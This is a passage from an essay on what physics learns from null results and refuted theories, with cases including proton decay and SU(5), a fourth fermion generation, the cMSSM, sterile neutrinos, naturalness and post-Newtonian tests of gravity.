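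But experimenters would still learn more from a signal, because measuring the product would rule out values both above and below the measured one. A null result rules out only values above the limit, and it is more secure partly because that conclusion is weaker.

It also becomes ambiguous when physicists apply it to a particular particle. When ATLAS published its scan, the strictest limit on the most commonly tested kind of interaction came from LUX-ZEPLIN, the successor to the LUX detector. Such limits assume that the particle makes up all the dark matter. If it makes up only a tenth, a tenth as many particles pass through the detector, and the limit on its interaction becomes ten times weaker. Most models in ATLAS's main scan predicted too little dark matter, so the experimenters weakened the limits accordingly and assumed that something else, which the detectors couldn't register, supplied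 the rest.

Predicting how much dark matter a model produces also requires assumptions about the early universe. Baer and colleagues point out that other particles could have decayed and either added neutralinos or diluted them. In ATLAS's main scan, the requirement that a model not produce too much dark matter alone excluded 96% of the bino models, far more than the 11.6% that ATLAS's own results excluded. If the neutralinos were diluted, many of those models would be possible again with the same collider data.

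## What was learned when whole speculative theories failed?

Most failed searches leave some version of a theory viable, but experiments have ruled out every version of a few speculative theories. Those theories drop out of what Wells calls the theory canon, the set of theories still under consideration. He thinks such refutations affect research especially strongly because people working on the theory must turn to something else. He also remarks that most refuted theories are abandoned with little notice and that few people look back at them.

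### Why so few theories can fail completely

Because of decoupling, experiments cannot refute most speculative theories outright as long as the Standard Model agrees with the data. On a graph of a theory's parameters with the Standard Model at the origin, points close enough to the origin also agree with the data. Experimenters can therefore refute the whole theory only if its parameter space stops short of the origin.

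Wells gives the example of minimal no-scale supergravity, a version of supersymmetry that sets one of the usual mass parameters to zero. If the other mass parameter is too large, the lightest partner particle is no longer a neutralino and can't be the dark matter. The partner masses therefore have an upper limit, and experiments at the Tevatron, a collider near Chicago, excluded all the masses below it. Physicists could refute this theory because they had required it to supply the dark matter. In general, a theory that has to explain a particular fact can't have arbitrarily small effects, because then it wouldn't explain the fact.

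Physicists can also exclude the region around the origin with a non-experimental rule, most often a limit on how finely a theory's parameters may be tuned. Wells accepts this if those who announce a refutation state exactly which theory has failed and which extra rules they applied, but he complains that they often don't.

### Minimal SU(5) and the lifetime of the proton

Grand unified theories treat the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces as aspects of a single force at very high energies. The simplest, minimal SU(5) (named after the symmetry it assumes), groups quarks with electrons and neutrinos, which explains why the charges of the proton and electron cancel exactly. But this grouping also requires new force carriers, called X bosons, that can turn quarks into positrons, the antiparticles of electrons. The theory therefore predicts that protons decay, most often into a positron and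 a neutral pion.

The predicted lifetime is roughly

τ ≈ M⁴ / (α²m⁵)

in units where the speed of light and Planck's constant equal one. Here M is the mass of the X boson, α the strength of the unified force and m the mass of the proton. Theorists couldn't simply make M larger to protect the theory, because M is also the energy at which the three forces become equally strong, and the measured strengths put that near 10¹⁵ GeV. Doubling M multiplies the lifetime by 16, so small uncertainties in M made the prediction rather vague. Early versions gave 10²⁹ to 10³⁰ years, according to *Deep Underground Science and Engineering Laboratory* (2011). The later figure in *Search for Proton Decay via p→νK+ using 260 kiloton·year data of Super-Kamiokande* (2014) is 10³¹ years, give or take a factor of ten.

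Experimenters can test such lifetimes by watching many protons at once. In 1983 the IMB experiment reported on 80 days of watching 3,300 tonnes of water, which contains about 10³³ protons. A lifetime of 10³⁰ years would mean about a thousand decays a year in that much water. IMB found none of the expected kind and set a lower limit of 6.5 × 10³¹ years, which excluded most of the predicted range. Later results from IMB and two Japanese detectors, Kamiokande and Super-Kamiokande, excluded the rest. Takenaka, Abe and colleagues (2020), in *Search for proton decay via p→e+π0 and p→μ+π0*, raised the limit to 2.4 × 10³⁴ years. If the lifetime had been 10³² years, the longest that minimal SU(5) allowed, about 1,500 protons would have decayed in the water they monitored, but they found no candidates.

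The theory also failed a second test. It predicted about 0.21 for sin²θ, the number that sets the couplings of the Z, but the measured value is about 0.23. *Supersymmetry and Grand Unification* treats this as sufficient to exclude minimal unification without supersymmetry, even without the evidence from proton decay. The mismatch showed that the three forces don't quite reach the same strength at any energy, and how large the gap is. Adding supersymmetric partners changes how the strengths vary with energy and brings them together near 10¹⁶ GeV. This also raises M, and a tenfold increase in M lengthens the proton's lifetime by a factor of 10,000, so supersymmetry addressed both failures.

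Supersymmetry also gave protons a new way to decay, into a positively charged kaon and an antineutrino. With minimal assumptions and partner masses near 1,000 GeV, theorists expected this to happen within 10³¹ years. By 2014 the experimental lower limit on the proton's lifetime for this decay was 5.9 × 10³³ years. Murayama and Pierce, in *Not Even Decoupling Can Save Minimal Supersymmetric SU(5)*, had already declared minimal supersymmetric SU(5) excluded using a weaker limit, 6.7 × 10³² years. They argued that it would be excluded even if some of the partner particles were very heavy.

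Yet *Upper Limit on the Proton Lifetime in Minimal Supersymetric SU(5)* (2021) calculates what future detectors could find if the theory is true, and treats it as ruled out only under very strict definitions of naturalness. Wells points out that the refutation holds only if physicists put a tight limit on fine-tuning or ignore small extra interactions that unknown physics at still higher energies could add. People who disagree about whether the theory is ruled out may therefore just mean different things by "minimal".

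Longer proton lifetimes do not refute the general idea of unification. Physicists still study theories based on larger symmetries, such as SO(10) and E₆, and a rearranged version of SU(5) called flipped SU(5). *On Unification and Nucleon Decay in Supersymmetric Grand Unified Theories* notes that protons might not decay at all in one class of flipped models. Theories that do predict a lifetime typically give a range spanning two or three powers of ten. Experimenters have responded by looking for more kinds of decay. In August 2026, *Search for proton decay into a single charged antilepton* reported no sign of protons decaying into a positron or an antimuon plus an invisible massless particle. If experimenters do see a decay, its products will help physicists choose among the remaining theories, since flipped SU(5) predicts a larger share of decays with an antimuon than most other models do.

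The search for proton decay also led to discoveries about neutrinos. Kamiokande and IMB recorded neutrinos from the supernova of 1987, and in 1998 Super-Kamiokande showed that neutrinos change type, using the same atmospheric neutrinos that form the background to proton decay. These discoveries are a good reason to have built the detectors. They don't show that refuting SU(5) was informative, because physicists would have made them even if protons had decayed at the rate SU(5) predicted.

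### A fourth generation of matter

Theorists had no comparable freedom to repair the idea of a fourth generation of quarks and leptons. The idea is mathematically consistent, and the count of neutrinos at LEP excluded it only if the fourth neutrino was lighter than about 45.6 GeV. Precision measurements at LEP also ruled out the simplest version, in which the new particles all have nearly the same mass. But according to *Extra doublets* (2013), updated measurements around 2000 led several physicists to conclude that a fourth generation was possible after all, provided the new quarks and leptons differed suitably in mass. Physicists wrote more than 500 papers on the subject in the decade before 2012.

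Heavy particles usually have small effects on processes at lower energies. But quarks get their mass from the Higgs field, so a heavier quark also interacts more strongly with the Higgs boson, and in some processes this offsets the effect of its greater mass. The most important such process is how the Large Hadron Collider produces Higgs bosons. Two gluons, the carriers of the strong force, merge into a Higgs boson through a short-lived loop of quarks, nearly always top quarks. Each additional heavy quark would add about as much to the amplitude as the top quark does, however heavy it is. The two quarks of a fourth generation would therefore triple the amplitude, and because the production rate depends on the amplitude squared, they would multiply the rate by nine.

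This made the Higgs boson an excellent test even before anyone had produced a fourth-generation quark. The prediction for decays into two photons was less obvious because the contributions of the W particle and the new particles nearly cancel. *Sealing the fate of a fourth generation of fermions* (2012) calculates that this cancellation more than offsets the extra Higgs production, so the two-photon rate should be at least five times lower than in the Standard Model. In July 2012 ATLAS measured 1.9 ± 0.5 times the Standard Model rate and CMS 1.56 ± 0.43. Decays into taus should have been much more common than in the Standard Model, but experimenters had found hardly any. If the Higgs boson also decayed invisibly into fourth-generation neutrinos, there would be fewer taus, but also even fewer photons.

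Eberhardt, Herbert and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of a Higgs boson at a mass of 126 GeV*, combined these results with precision measurements of other particles. Because the fourth generation doesn't decouple, no choice of its masses reproduces the Standard Model's predictions. The usual formulas for comparing a theory with a special case of itself therefore don't apply. They used simulations to compare the two theories and excluded the fourth generation at 5.3 standard deviations, or 4.8 without the Tevatron's measurement of decays to bottom quarks. They called the fourth generation the first popular model of new physics that the collider had ruled out at the level physicists require for a discovery.

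The discovery of a Higgs boson refuted the theory of a fourth generation of fermions. *Searches for Higgs bosons in pp collisions* (2013) reports that CMS found an excess of three standard deviations near 126 GeV, but excluded a four-generation Higgs boson at that mass because the excess was much too small. Finding no Higgs boson at all would have counted against three generations as well as four.

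Two of the physicists involved drew a positive conclusion in a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, KIT (2012), stating that "there are exactly three fermion generations in the standard model", where "fermion" means a quark or lepton. This is a stronger conclusion than most refutations could support, and it was possible here because the number of generations must be a whole number. Two extra generations would fit even worse than one, since four more heavy quarks would multiply Higgs production by 25. Excluding a fourth generation therefore also excluded a fifth and sixth under the same assumptions. Since three generations were already known, three was the only number left.

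The exclusion depends on its assumptions. Eberhardt and colleagues warn that it may be weaker if there is more than one Higgs boson, and they assumed that the new quarks had masses between 400 and 800 GeV. Heavy quarks that get their mass without the Higgs field do decouple, and experimenters continue to look for them. Theorists no longer had to explain why there might be a fourth generation, though the result did not explain why there are three.

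### Killing the constrained supersymmetric model

In 2012, Balázs and colleagues calculated the odds of one version of supersymmetry, the constrained minimal supersymmetric model (cMSSM). It replaces more than a hundred free parameters with four parameters and a sign, chiefly by assuming that many partner particles have equal masses at very high energy. Bechtle, Camargo-Molina and colleagues write in *Killing the cMSSM softly* (2015) that finding or excluding the model had been the main goal of most supersymmetry researchers for 25 years.

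When its partner particles are heavy, the cMSSM looks like the Standard Model with dark matter added, so failed searches alone were unlikely to rule it out. The problem was the muon's anomalous magnetic moment, which exceeded the Standard Model's prediction by (28.7 ± 8.0) × 10⁻¹⁰ in the data that Bechtle and colleagues used. Light partner particles could explain the difference, but collider searches and the mass of the Higgs boson required heavy ones. Because the model ties the particles' masses together, it couldn't meet both requirements.

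Bechtle and colleagues wanted to know how bad this conflict was. They couldn't use the Standard Model as the rival, because it contains no dark matter particle and would lose any comparison however poorly the cMSSM fitted. So they asked how often the cMSSM would fit its own data this badly if it were true:

1. They calculated the model's predictions at 850 million points and found the point that best fitted the real measurements.
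2. They assumed that this point described nature and simulated about 1,000 sets of measurements with random errors.
3. They found the best-fitting point for each simulated set.
4. They counted the share of simulated sets that fitted at least as badly as the real data. This share is the p-value.

A standard formula would have given a p-value of 10.8% for one choice of measurements, but the simulations gave 4.9%. Other choices gave quite different answers:

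| Measurements included | p-value |
|---|---|
| Four combined Higgs rates | 8.3 ± 0.8% |
| Six Higgs rates | 1.9 ± 0.4% |
| Ten Higgs rates | 4.9 ± 0.7% |
| Eighty Higgs rates | 41.6 ± 4.4% |
| No Higgs rates | 1.3 ± 0.4% |
| Ten Higgs rates, without the muon's magnetism | 51 ± 3% |

The result for eighty rates is high because many of those rates measured the same thing. Suppose a model misses a quantity by three standard deviations, which would happen by chance about 0.3% of the time. If experimenters split the same data into ten separate measurements with ordinary scatter, the p-value of the whole fit rises to about 5%, because the measurements' good agreement with one another hides their disagreement with the model. Bechtle and colleagues therefore rejected the set of eighty and concluded that the cMSSM was excluded at 90% confidence or more. An earlier version of the analysis, *How alive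 is constrained SUSY really?* (2014), had put the confidence level above 95%. The "softly" in the later title refers to how the result depends on the choice of measurements.

The last row of the table has since become the most important. Bechtle and colleagues refused to drop the muon measurement because nobody should discard a result after seeing that it causes trouble. That was right in 2015, but theorists have since recalculated the Standard Model's prediction for reasons unrelated to supersymmetry. The hardest part of the prediction is the contribution from quarks and gluons. Theorists used to work it out from data on collisions of electrons and positrons, but in 2025 they adopted direct computer calculations of the strong force instead. *Precision Muon Physics* (2026) gives the old value of this contribution as 6,931 and the new one as 7,132, in units of 10⁻¹¹. The increase of about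 20 × 10⁻¹⁰ is most of the old discrepancy.

*Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2026) finds Fermilab's completed measurement fully compatible with the new prediction, but notes that the older method still disagrees with the new one and that physicists must understand why before they can make a firm comparison. If the new prediction holds, the main reason for rejecting the cMSSM no longer applies. The model would then have fitted the 2015 data well, though largely because its predictions were close to those of the Standard Model with dark matter added, and it may fit data collected since less well.

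In 2015 the failure also seemed to show what was wrong with the model. Bechtle and colleagues blamed the assumption that ties the masses of strongly interacting partners to those of the others, and urged experimenters to look for light partners of leptons in less restricted models. This was more useful than only ruling out the model, because it identified one assumption to give up. But the lesson relied on the same muon discrepancy as the exclusion did. People can draw a false lesson from a refutation if one of its inputs is wrong, and a more specific lesson makes more claims that may have to be withdrawn.

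### A sterile neutrino for two anomalies

The proposal of a light sterile neutrino began with data that nobody could explain. In the 1990s the LSND experiment at Los Alamos recorded too many electron antineutrinos in a beam that consisted mainly of other types. Neutrinos can change type as they travel. For two types, the probability is

P = sin²(2θ) × sin²(1.27 Δm² L/E)

where θ measures how strongly the types mix, Δm² is the difference between the squares of two neutrino masses in eV², L is the distance in metres and E the energy in MeV. LSND's antineutrinos had travelled only about 30 metres with energies of tens of MeV, so L/E was close to one, and an appreciable effect needed a Δm² of very roughly 1 eV². Other experiments have measured two such differences, both smaller than 0.003 eV². Three neutrinos can have only two independent differences, so a third value requires a fourth neutrino.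 And since the Z decays into only three light types, the fourth would have to be sterile, with no weak interactions of its own.

MiniBooNE, at Fermilab near Chicago, tested this by increasing both the distance and the energy about tenfold. As *Search for an Anomalous Excess of Single Photons* (2025) explains, this kept the ratio of distance to energy (L/E) the same but changed the likely sources of error. MiniBooNE also found an excess, mostly at low energies. But it identified particles by the rings of light they produced, and an electron makes almost the same ring as a photon, so the excess might not have come from electron neutrinos.

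MicroBooNE, a detector in the same beam, records detailed images of particle tracks in liquid argon and can usually tell electrons from photons. A sterile neutrino would let some muon neutrinos turn into electron neutrinos but would also remove some of the electron neutrinos already in the beam, and these two effects could cancel. The MicroBooNE team therefore used two beams with different proportions of muon and electron neutrinos, so that effects that cancelled in one would not cancel in the other. *Search for Light Sterile Neutrinos With Two Neutrino Beams at MicroBooNE* (December 2025) excluded, at 95% confidence, a single light sterile neutrino as the explanation of both anomalies. The excluded parameter values include all those that LSND allowed at 99% confidence and the vast majority of those that MiniBooNE allowed at 95%.

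Experimenters could rule out this sterile neutrino because it had to produce an excess of a known size. They didn't refute sterile neutrinos in general, because θ can be arbitrarily small, and the effects then disappear. The excesses that this sterile neutrino was meant to explain remain unexplained. MicroBooNE's physicists list several remaining candidates, including more than one sterile neutrino, neutrinos that decay and unknown particles produced in the beam. Two more liquid-argon detectors at other distances from the source will test whether the effect changes with distance, as it should if neutrinos are changing type.

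Sterile neutrinos had also seemed to explain a third puzzle. When physicists place strong radioactive sources next to tanks of gallium, the neutrinos cause about a fifth fewer reactions than expected. *Reassessing the gallium anomaly using self-consistent electron wave functions* (2025) finds that a sterile neutrino could account for this only if it mixed strongly with electron neutrinos, with sin²(2θ) between about 0.16 and 0.54. Results from reactors and the Sun disfavour such strong mixing. The KATRIN experiment in Karlsruhe measures the energies of electrons from decaying tritium, and a sterile neutrino would put a kink in their spectrum. *Sterile-neutrino search based on 259 days of KATRIN data* (2025) found no kink, which excluded much of the range that would explain the gallium results.

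Physicists still consider the sterile neutrino as an explanation for the gallium results because nobody has found a plausible alternative. Deutsch would expect this, since he argues that people can't drop a problematic explanation until they have a better one. But the experimenters may also have misjudged something ordinary, as those at OPERA did. Popper thought that a good refutation leaves people with a new problem, but this problem is more than twenty years older than the refutation. The main gain is that physicists can stop expecting one particle to solve all of it.

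### Did the null results discredit naturalness?

Naturalness is the expectation that a theory shouldn't need delicate cancellations between unrelated numbers. Heavy particles contribute to the square of the Higgs boson's mass, and the contributions grow with the particles' own masses. Suppose two contributions are 1,000,000 and −984,375 GeV². They leave 15,625 GeV², which is the square of 125 GeV. If the first were 1% larger, the result would change by 64%. If the contributions were a hundred times as large but still left 15,625 GeV², the same 1% increase would change the result by 6,400%. Supersymmetric partners would cancel most of these contributions, but only if the partners weren't too heavy. Naturalness was therefore a major reason physicists expected to find them at the Large Hadron Collider.

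Wells sees a practical advantage in the naturalness principle. It lets physicists refute theories that decouple, such as supersymmetry, extra dimensions and a Higgs boson made of smaller parts, and it encourages theorists to work on ideas that experimenters can test soon. Wells is baffled that people who want testable theories object to it. But this convenience is no reason to think that delicate cancellations don't occur in nature, and a theory that can be refuted only by assuming naturalness may still be true.

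The failed searches therefore count against supersymmetry combined with a limit on fine-tuning, and physicists have to decide which to give up. Other natural explanations of the light Higgs boson also predicted new particles within reach, and experimenters haven't found those either. The searches have therefore weakened the shared assumption of naturalness more than any one theory, since each theory survives in versions with heavier particles. But the limit on fine-tuning is flexible, and a physicist who insists on a limit of 10 will disagree with one who accepts 200 about whether naturalness has failed. *Supersymmetry searches in CMS Run 2* examines models whose sensitivity, by one measure, is below 200. CMS's searches clearly affected even this restricted set, but they didn't rule out all of it, and the surviving models tend to have heavier partner particles.

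Defenders of naturalness can point to earlier successes. In 1974 Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee used the small mass difference between two kaons to estimate that the charm quark should weigh about 1.5 GeV, and experimenters found it within months. Physicists now often describe this as an argument from naturalness. *Cosmological consequences of spontaneous symmetry breaking* (2025) concludes that such reasoning has proved itself as a tool for discovery, but that nothing guarantees it will keep working at higher energies. It also fails badly for the energy of empty space, which is about 120 powers of ten smaller than a simple estimate suggests.

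Part of the disagreement comes from the word "naturalness". Profumo (2026), in *What Naturalness Measures*, distinguishes three ideas. The first, from 't Hooft, is that a small number is natural if setting it to zero would give the theory an extra symmetry, which protects the number from large corrections. The second, which Profumo takes from the philosopher Porter Williams, is that physics at low energies shouldn't depend on the details of physics at much higher energies. The third is a numerical score like the 64 above.

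The collider's results don't affect 't Hooft's idea, because it doesn't apply to numbers that no symmetry protects. They seriously challenge the second idea, which is based on how quantum field theories usually behave and seems to fail for the Higgs boson. Profumo shows that the score depends on arbitrary choices. In the example above, raising the underlying mass by 1%, rather than raising its square by 1%, would give a score of about 128 instead of 64, even though the theory is the same.

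Profumo suggests that the objective part is the shape of the relation between a theory's parameters and what people observe, such as a power law or an exponential. This shape is more stable than the score, but it too depends on which changes of variable are admissible. An observable equal to e^(−p) is exponential in p, but it is proportional to q if q = e^(−p). Profumo applies the proposal mainly to dark matter and gravity, and accepts that the second idea has a sound basis for the Higgs boson.

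Profumo sees the null results as an ordinary failed expectation. He thinks physicists who felt that a fundamental principle had collapsed had trusted it more than they had grounds to. He also criticizes Hossenfelder for treating all three ideas as a matter of beauty, which makes them seem easier to dismiss than they are. His objection seems fair for the second idea, though her criticism fits the way many physicists used the score.

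The searches did at least narrow the possible explanations for the Higgs boson's lightness. Before the collider started running, physicists could hope that the particles responsible were just beyond the reach of earlier experiments. They now know that the Higgs boson has no strongly interacting partners of the most easily detected kinds up to around 2,000 GeV, and any explanation has to be consistent with that. In twin Higgs models, for example, the particles responsible don't interact through the strong force, so proton collisions would rarely produce them. These models also predict that the Higgs boson's couplings differ slightly from the Standard Model's, so measuring those couplings more precisely could provide evidence against the models.

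## Is elimination worth anything if the right theory is not on the list?

Ruling out a theory's rivals shows that the theory is true only if the true theory was among the candidates. Physicists could be fairly confident of this for beta decay, because relativity allowed only five forms of the interaction. They can rarely be so confident about a general theory of gravity or matter, because nobody knows how many such theories are possible. Some philosophers therefore deny that elimination gives a good reason to believe the surviving theory. Physicists who study gravity partly answer this objection by testing whole classes of theories together, including theories nobody has written down.

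### Norton and Earman on general relativity

The philosophers John Norton and John Earman both defend elimination, and both use Einstein's theory of gravity as their main example. As McCoy explains, Norton reconstructs Einstein's route to general relativity roughly like this:

1. The equations of gravity make some measure of the curvature of spacetime proportional to the energy and momentum of matter.
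2. The equations take the same form in every system of coordinates.
3. They agree with Newton's theory in the conditions where Newton's theory works.
4. They conserve energy and momentum.
5. Therefore the measure of curvature is the one Einstein chose, now called the Einstein tensor.

The first premise defines a "universe" of theories that is supposed to contain the true one, and the next three eliminate members of it. Norton thinks that experience supports all three, except possibly the second. In a similar reconstruction, the philosopher Jon Dorling adds the condition that the equations contain no derivatives above second order, as in Newton's theory. Some such restriction is necessary because more complicated equations can also meet the other conditions.

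Norton advises philosophers to make the universe of theories very large, so that the premise defining it claims little and is unlikely to be false. McCoy objects that a universe containing every logically possible theory would be useless, because no amount of evidence could narrow it to one theory. So the universe must be neither too small nor too large, and McCoy finds no rule in Norton's work for choosing the right size.

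Earman was more cautious about general relativity. He thought that a theory can become dominant because it has survived a search through its rivals or because nobody has proposed any, and that general relativity fell in between. Einstein's arguments made the theory look almost inevitable, so for decades few people looked for alternatives. When physicists did look, they found what Earman called a "zoo" of them. He concluded that earlier physicists had not been justified in thinking general relativity highly probable. As a remedy, he proposed a "theory of theories", which would classify possible theories of gravity by their general properties so that experiments could eliminate whole classes of them.

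### Stanford's unconceived alternatives

Kyle Stanford argues that the early history of general relativity is typical. In the past, scientists who eliminated all the rivals they could think of usually failed to think of the theory that later replaced their own. He infers that scientists today are probably in the same position, so they shouldn't believe a theory about remote matters, such as the constitution of matter or the distant past, merely because it has outlasted its known rivals. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, compares this with the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's complaint that the best available explanation may be only the best of a bad lot. Stanford goes further than van Fraassen by using the historical record to argue that this is usually the case.

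Stanford accepts some eliminations. If five people were in an isolated manor when a murder took place, and four have alibis, a detective can reasonably accuse the fifth. Magnus thinks Stanford's objection is sound if it applies only where scientists have no good reason to think their list is complete. He rejects a broader version, in which an unconceived theory is always as well supported as the accepted one. In 1785 every observation of moving bodies was compatible with special relativity, because nobody had measured anything fast enough to distinguish it from Newtonian mechanics. But by the standards of the time, physicists would have had no more reason to take special relativity seriously than to worry that they were dreaming.

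Suppose physicists give each of ten known theories a probability of 6% and give the remaining 40% to theories that nobody has thought of. Experiments then rule out nine of the ten. If the unknown theories, taken together, predicted the results as well as the survivor did, the survivor's probability rises only to 13%, and the probability that the truth lies outside the list rises to 87%. If they made the results a tenth as probable as the survivor did, the survivor's probability rises to 60%. How much the survivor gains therefore depends on what the unknown theories predict, and it seems impossible to calculate the predictions of a theory that nobody has formulated.

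### Ten numbers for many theories

For gravity in the Solar System, physicists can come surprisingly close to covering all the possible theories. The parametrised post-Newtonian (PPN) framework covers metric theories, in which matter and light respond to gravity only through the metric of spacetime, the rule that gives the distances and times between nearby events. Gravity in the Solar System is weak and the planets move slowly compared with light, so any metric theory that works there must give Newton's results plus small corrections. *Was Einstein Right?* (2014) reports that, under some assumptions about the form of the corrections, ten coefficients cover all the possibilities.

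Two of them, γ (gamma) and β (beta), matter most for the Sun's gravity. If U = GM/(rc²), where M is the Sun's mass and r the distance from its centre, the parts of the metric that govern time and space are

g(time) = −1 + 2U − 2βU²

g(space) = 1 + 2γU

U is about two millionths at the Sun's surface, so the corrections are tiny. γ measures how much a given mass curves space. β measures how far the combined gravity of two masses departs from the sum of their separate effects. In general relativity both equal one. Arthur Eddington introduced the two numbers in 1922, according to *Parameterized second post-Newtonian framework with conservation Laws* (2021), and Kenneth Nordtvedt and Clifford Will later developed the full framework.

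Each metric theory corresponds to a point in a ten-dimensional space. Smeenk (2018), in *Gaining Access to the Early Universe*, stresses that this space includes possible theories as well as published ones. A measurement of γ excludes every theory with a different γ. Experimenters can infer γ from the data using only assumptions that all metric theories share, so they don't need to know the rest of a theory to exclude it. If a theorist invents a new metric theory, its γ will show whether experiments have already excluded it.

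### Measuring gamma and beta

Radio signals take slightly longer to travel past the Sun than they would if the Sun had no mass. For a signal sent to a spacecraft and back, the extra time is

(1 + γ) × (2GM/c³) × ln(4r₁r₂/b²)

where r₁ and r₂ are the distances of the Earth and the spacecraft from the Sun, and b is how close the signal passes to the Sun's centre. If the spacecraft is seven times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and the signal passes two solar radii from the centre, general relativity predicts a delay of about 250 microseconds. If masses didn't curve space at all, γ would be zero and the delay would be half as long.

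The best measurement of γ still comes from the Cassini spacecraft, which passed behind the Sun, as seen from Earth, in 2002. Its value is γ − 1 = (2.1 ± 2.3) × 10⁻⁵, which agrees with general relativity. Radio telescopes have measured γ independently from the bending of light, with an uncertainty about five times larger. *Post-Newtonian Constraints on Scalar-Tensor Gravity* (Karam, Sánchez López and Terente Díaz, 2026) gives the radio result as γ − 1 = (−0.8 ± 1.2) × 10⁻⁴.

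β is harder to isolate. The advance of Mercury's orbit, which is 43 arcseconds per century in general relativity, is proportional to (2 + 2γ − β)/3 in other metric theories. *Parameterized Post-Newtonian Analysis of Quadratic Gravity and Solar System Constraints* (2026) gives the traditional limit from Mercury as |2γ − β − 1| < 3 × 10⁻³. Ryan Park and colleagues did much better in 2017 with radio tracking of MESSENGER, a spacecraft in orbit around Mercury. Taking γ from Cassini, they found β − 1 = (−2.7 ± 3.9) × 10⁻⁵. This bound is less independent than the one on γ, because a slight flattening of the Sun also makes Mercury's orbit advance, and the analysis has to separate the two effects.

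### What Cassini did to a rival theory

Brans–Dicke theory, which Carl Brans and Robert Dicke published in 1961, was the best-known rival of general relativity for many years. It adds a field that lets the strength of gravity vary from place to place. An adjustable number, ω (omega), determines how much the field matters, and larger values of ω make it matter less. If the field has no mass, the formulas in Karam and colleagues' paper reduce to

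γ = (1 + ω)/(2 + ω)

and therefore 1 − γ = 1/(2 + ω). If ω were 6, γ would be 0.875, and the delay of 250 microseconds would shrink to about 234.

Cassini's central value for γ is slightly above one, which Brans–Dicke theory doesn't allow. Two standard deviations below that value, 1 − γ is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, so ω must be at least about 40,000. In *Bayesian test of Brans-Dicke theories with planetary ephemerides*, Mariani, Minazzoli and colleagues (2023) obtained a similar limit from the orbits of the planets. Brans–Dicke theory predicts that planets fall slightly differently depending on how much energy their own gravity contains. Ignoring this effect, they found that 1 − γ had to be below 2.50 × 10⁻⁵ at 99.7% confidence. Including it raised the limit to 2.83 × 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to an ω of about 35,000. The bound therefore depended partly on an approximation that earlier analyses had treated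 as harmless.

No such measurement can refute the whole theory, because its predictions approach those of general relativity as ω grows. BepiColombo, a European and Japanese mission to Mercury, should tighten the limit. *Solar System Experiments in the Search for Dark Energy and Dark Matter* (2025) gives the mission's target precision for γ as a few parts in a million. If it measured γ to three parts in a million and found no difference from one, ω would have to exceed roughly 300,000. Murakami, Jones and Besse (2026), in *Updates and upcoming operation plans of BepiColombo/Mio*, expect regular scientific observations to start in April 2027.

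### Theories that the ten numbers miss

The framework has gaps of its own. Its ten numbers are constants, which is right only if every field that affects gravity has a long range. If the extra field in Brans–Dicke theory has mass, its influence fades with distance. Karam and colleagues show that γ then depends on the distance r:

γ(r) = (1 − αe^(−r/λ)) / (1 + αe^(−r/λ))

Here α equals 1/(2ω + 3) and λ is the range of the field. With ω at 6, the theory passes the Cassini test if λ is less than about a ninth of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Mercury's orbit is a much stricter test, because a field with a range comparable to the size of the orbit would make the orbit advance even without the usual corrections. Karam and colleagues use an approximate formula that would require λ to be less than about an eightieth of the Earth–Sun distance. They warn that this limit is rough, since the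 analysis of the orbit assumed general relativity.

Dorling's version of the argument for general relativity leaves out quadratic gravity, because its equations contain higher derivatives than Einstein's. Quadratic gravity adds two massive fields, whose effects on γ cancel exactly if their masses are equal. *Parameterized Post-Newtonian Analysis of Quadratic Gravity and Solar System Constraints* therefore combines Cassini's measurement of γ with data on Mercury's orbit, and finds that both fields must have ranges shorter than about a twenty-fourth of the Earth–Sun distance.

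Pitts (2017), in *Underconsideration in Space-time and Particle Physics*, argues that specialists in general relativity have overlooked what may be its most serious rival, a theory in which the graviton has a small mass. Particle physicists knew of the idea, but leading physicists had presented a theorem that seemed to rule out every version of it. An exception appeared in print in 1972, but few people noticed it until others rediscovered it in 2010. Specialists in general relativity disliked the fixed background geometry that the standard version requires. Influential early classifications of theories of gravity left out theories with a massive graviton.

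Pitts compares Maxwell's theory with versions of electromagnetism in which the photon has mass. As with other theories that decouple, no result could refute every massive version without also refuting Maxwell's theory. No single mass is very probable, but Pitts thinks the massive theories may have a respectable probability as a group. If so, physicists who leave them off the list will overestimate the probability of the theory that remains.

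This supports Stanford, since capable people left a serious theory off their list for bad reasons. But the omission did less harm than it would have if physicists had tested one theory at a time. Once somebody works out how γ varies with distance for a massive field, physicists can apply Cassini's data to it without sending another spacecraft.

### The neutron-star merger of 2017

Solar System tests barely constrain theories designed to match general relativity there and differ from it elsewhere. Many theorists have proposed such theories to explain why the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Their extra field has effects that are large over cosmic distances but nearly vanish near massive bodies such as the Sun, so Cassini wouldn't have detected it. In many of these theories, the field also changes the speed of gravitational waves, which are ripples in spacetime.

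On 17 August 2017 the LIGO and Virgo detectors recorded gravitational waves from two neutron stars that had collided roughly 130 million light years away. About 1.7 seconds after the waves showed the stars merging, a satellite detected a burst of gamma rays, a form of light, from the same event. The calculation of the difference in speed is short:

1. To be cautious, the experimenters assumed a distance of only 85 million light years, which light crosses in about 2.7 × 10¹⁵ seconds.
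2. If the waves and the gamma rays set out together, the waves gained 1.7 seconds on the way. They were then faster than light by about 7 parts in 10¹⁶.
3. If the gamma rays set out as much as 10 seconds later, the waves lost about 8.3 seconds on the way. They were then slower than light by about 3 parts in 10¹⁵.

The fractional difference between the speeds of gravity and light lies between −3 × 10⁻¹⁵ and +7 × 10⁻¹⁶. The lower limit is weaker because it depends on how long the merged stars might have taken to produce gamma rays.

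Theorists had already collected a large family of these theories into one framework, named after Gregory Horndeski, in which certain terms make the speed of gravity differ from that of light. Within weeks of the announcement, several groups pointed out that the merger had ruled out theories in which those terms have an appreciable effect today. These included versions that nobody had studied individually, but not Brans–Dicke theory, whose gravitational waves travel at the speed of light for any value of ω.

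The argument from the merger also has a loophole. In 2018 Claudia de Rham and Scott Melville noted that many of the theories are approximations that stop working at about the frequency of the waves LIGO detects. Gravity could therefore travel at a different speed from light at the much longer wavelengths that matter in cosmology, but at the same speed as light at LIGO's frequencies. This would require the unknown theory behind the approximation to behave in a particular way, but the measurement alone doesn't rule it out.

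### Why tests in different regimes have to be combined

Smeenk calls the support that general relativity gets from the PPN framework "local". The tests show that general relativity, or any theory that makes the same predictions in the Solar System, does better there than other metric theories. Many different theories can share the same values for all ten PPN parameters. Cassini could not distinguish general relativity from the theories that the merger later excluded, and the merger could not rule out Brans–Dicke theory with a small ω.

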